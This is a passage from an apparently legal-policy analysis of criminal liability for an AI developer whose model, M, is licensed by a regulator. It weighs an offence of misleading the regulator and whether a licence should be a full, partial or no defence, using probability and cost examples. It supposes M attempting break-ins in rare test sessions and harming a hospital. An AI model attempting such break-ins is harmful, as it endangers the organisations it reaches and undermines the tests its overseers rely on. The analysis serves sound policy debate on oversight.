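A regulator depends on information from the company, so lawmakers could make it a crime to mislead the regulator knowingly or recklessly. Suppose an earlier version of M attempts a break-in once in a million sessions. A programme of 3 million test sessions has about a 5% chance of recording no attempts. If the developer runs ten such programmes, the chance that at least one records none is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Submitting only the results of a programme with no attempts would be a lie by omission, and a prosecutor could act on it before M hurt anyone.

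The offence could also discourage honesty. Employees might stop writing down worries that a prosecutor could later quote, and a company that fears bad news can avoid looking for it. The law would need to require particular tests and protect people who report doubts in good faith. A newer problem is that a developer may mislead the regulator unintentionally if it uses an AI model to analyse millions of sessions and the analysis is wrong. Including recklessness in the offence would help, because a company that submitted such an analysis without checking a sample by hand could still be guilty.

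### The licence as a full, partial or no defence

If a licence is a full defence, a developer that complied with it cannot be convicted after a disaster. This is fair to a company that was honest with the regulator and followed its instructions. It also gives developers a strong reason to apply for a licence, and prevents a jury that has seen only the harm to the hospital from overruling experts who also weighed M's benefits. The American rule in *Riegel* for approved medical devices rests on similar reasoning.

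The drawback is that the company has less reason to improve. Suppose that after the regulator licenses M with ordinary safeguards, somebody publishes the better method, which costs £50 million a year and cuts expected break-ins from one a year to one every ten years. Suppose also that without a defence the company would be fined £200 million for each conviction, with a 50% chance of conviction if it keeps the old safeguards and 10% if it adopts the new ones.

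| | Cost of the method | Expected fines with no defence | Total with no defence | Total with a full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old safeguards** | 0 | 1 × 50% × £200m = £100m | £100m | 0 |
| **Better method** | £50m | 0.1 × 10% × £200m = £2m | £52m | £50m |

A company that cares only about money buys the better method if it has no defence but keeps the old one if it has a full defence, even though the better method would save outsiders an expected £180 million a year. The regulator could add the better method to the licence, but only after learning about it and completing its own procedures.

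A partial defence could protect the company only against risks that it had disclosed and the regulator had assessed. If M's file covered break-ins and the regulator had accepted the remaining risk, the prosecutor would have to prove that the company's procedures were unreasonable. If the file omitted break-ins, the company would have to prove that its procedures were reasonable. The company would also lose the protection if it failed to report something important it had learned, for example from an alert like the one on 27 June. This would encourage disclosure and keep some pressure on the company to improve.

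It would also produce long arguments about what the regulator knew. A developer could list every imaginable danger in a 10,000-page file and later claim to have disclosed whatever went wrong. The regulator could limit protection to the risks discussed in its written decision, but it would then have to write much longer decisions.

If a licence were no defence, the company would have the strongest incentive to prevent harm, and a captured regulator would do less damage. A British nuclear licence gives no protection from claims for compensation, and in *Wyeth* the approval of a drug's label gave none either. Those cases concern compensation, though, whereas a conviction would condemn a company as criminal for releasing a model that the state itself had examined and allowed. Some developers might decide that applying was not worth the trouble and move abroad. A judge could take the licence into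 account when setting the fine, but the company would still have a criminal record.
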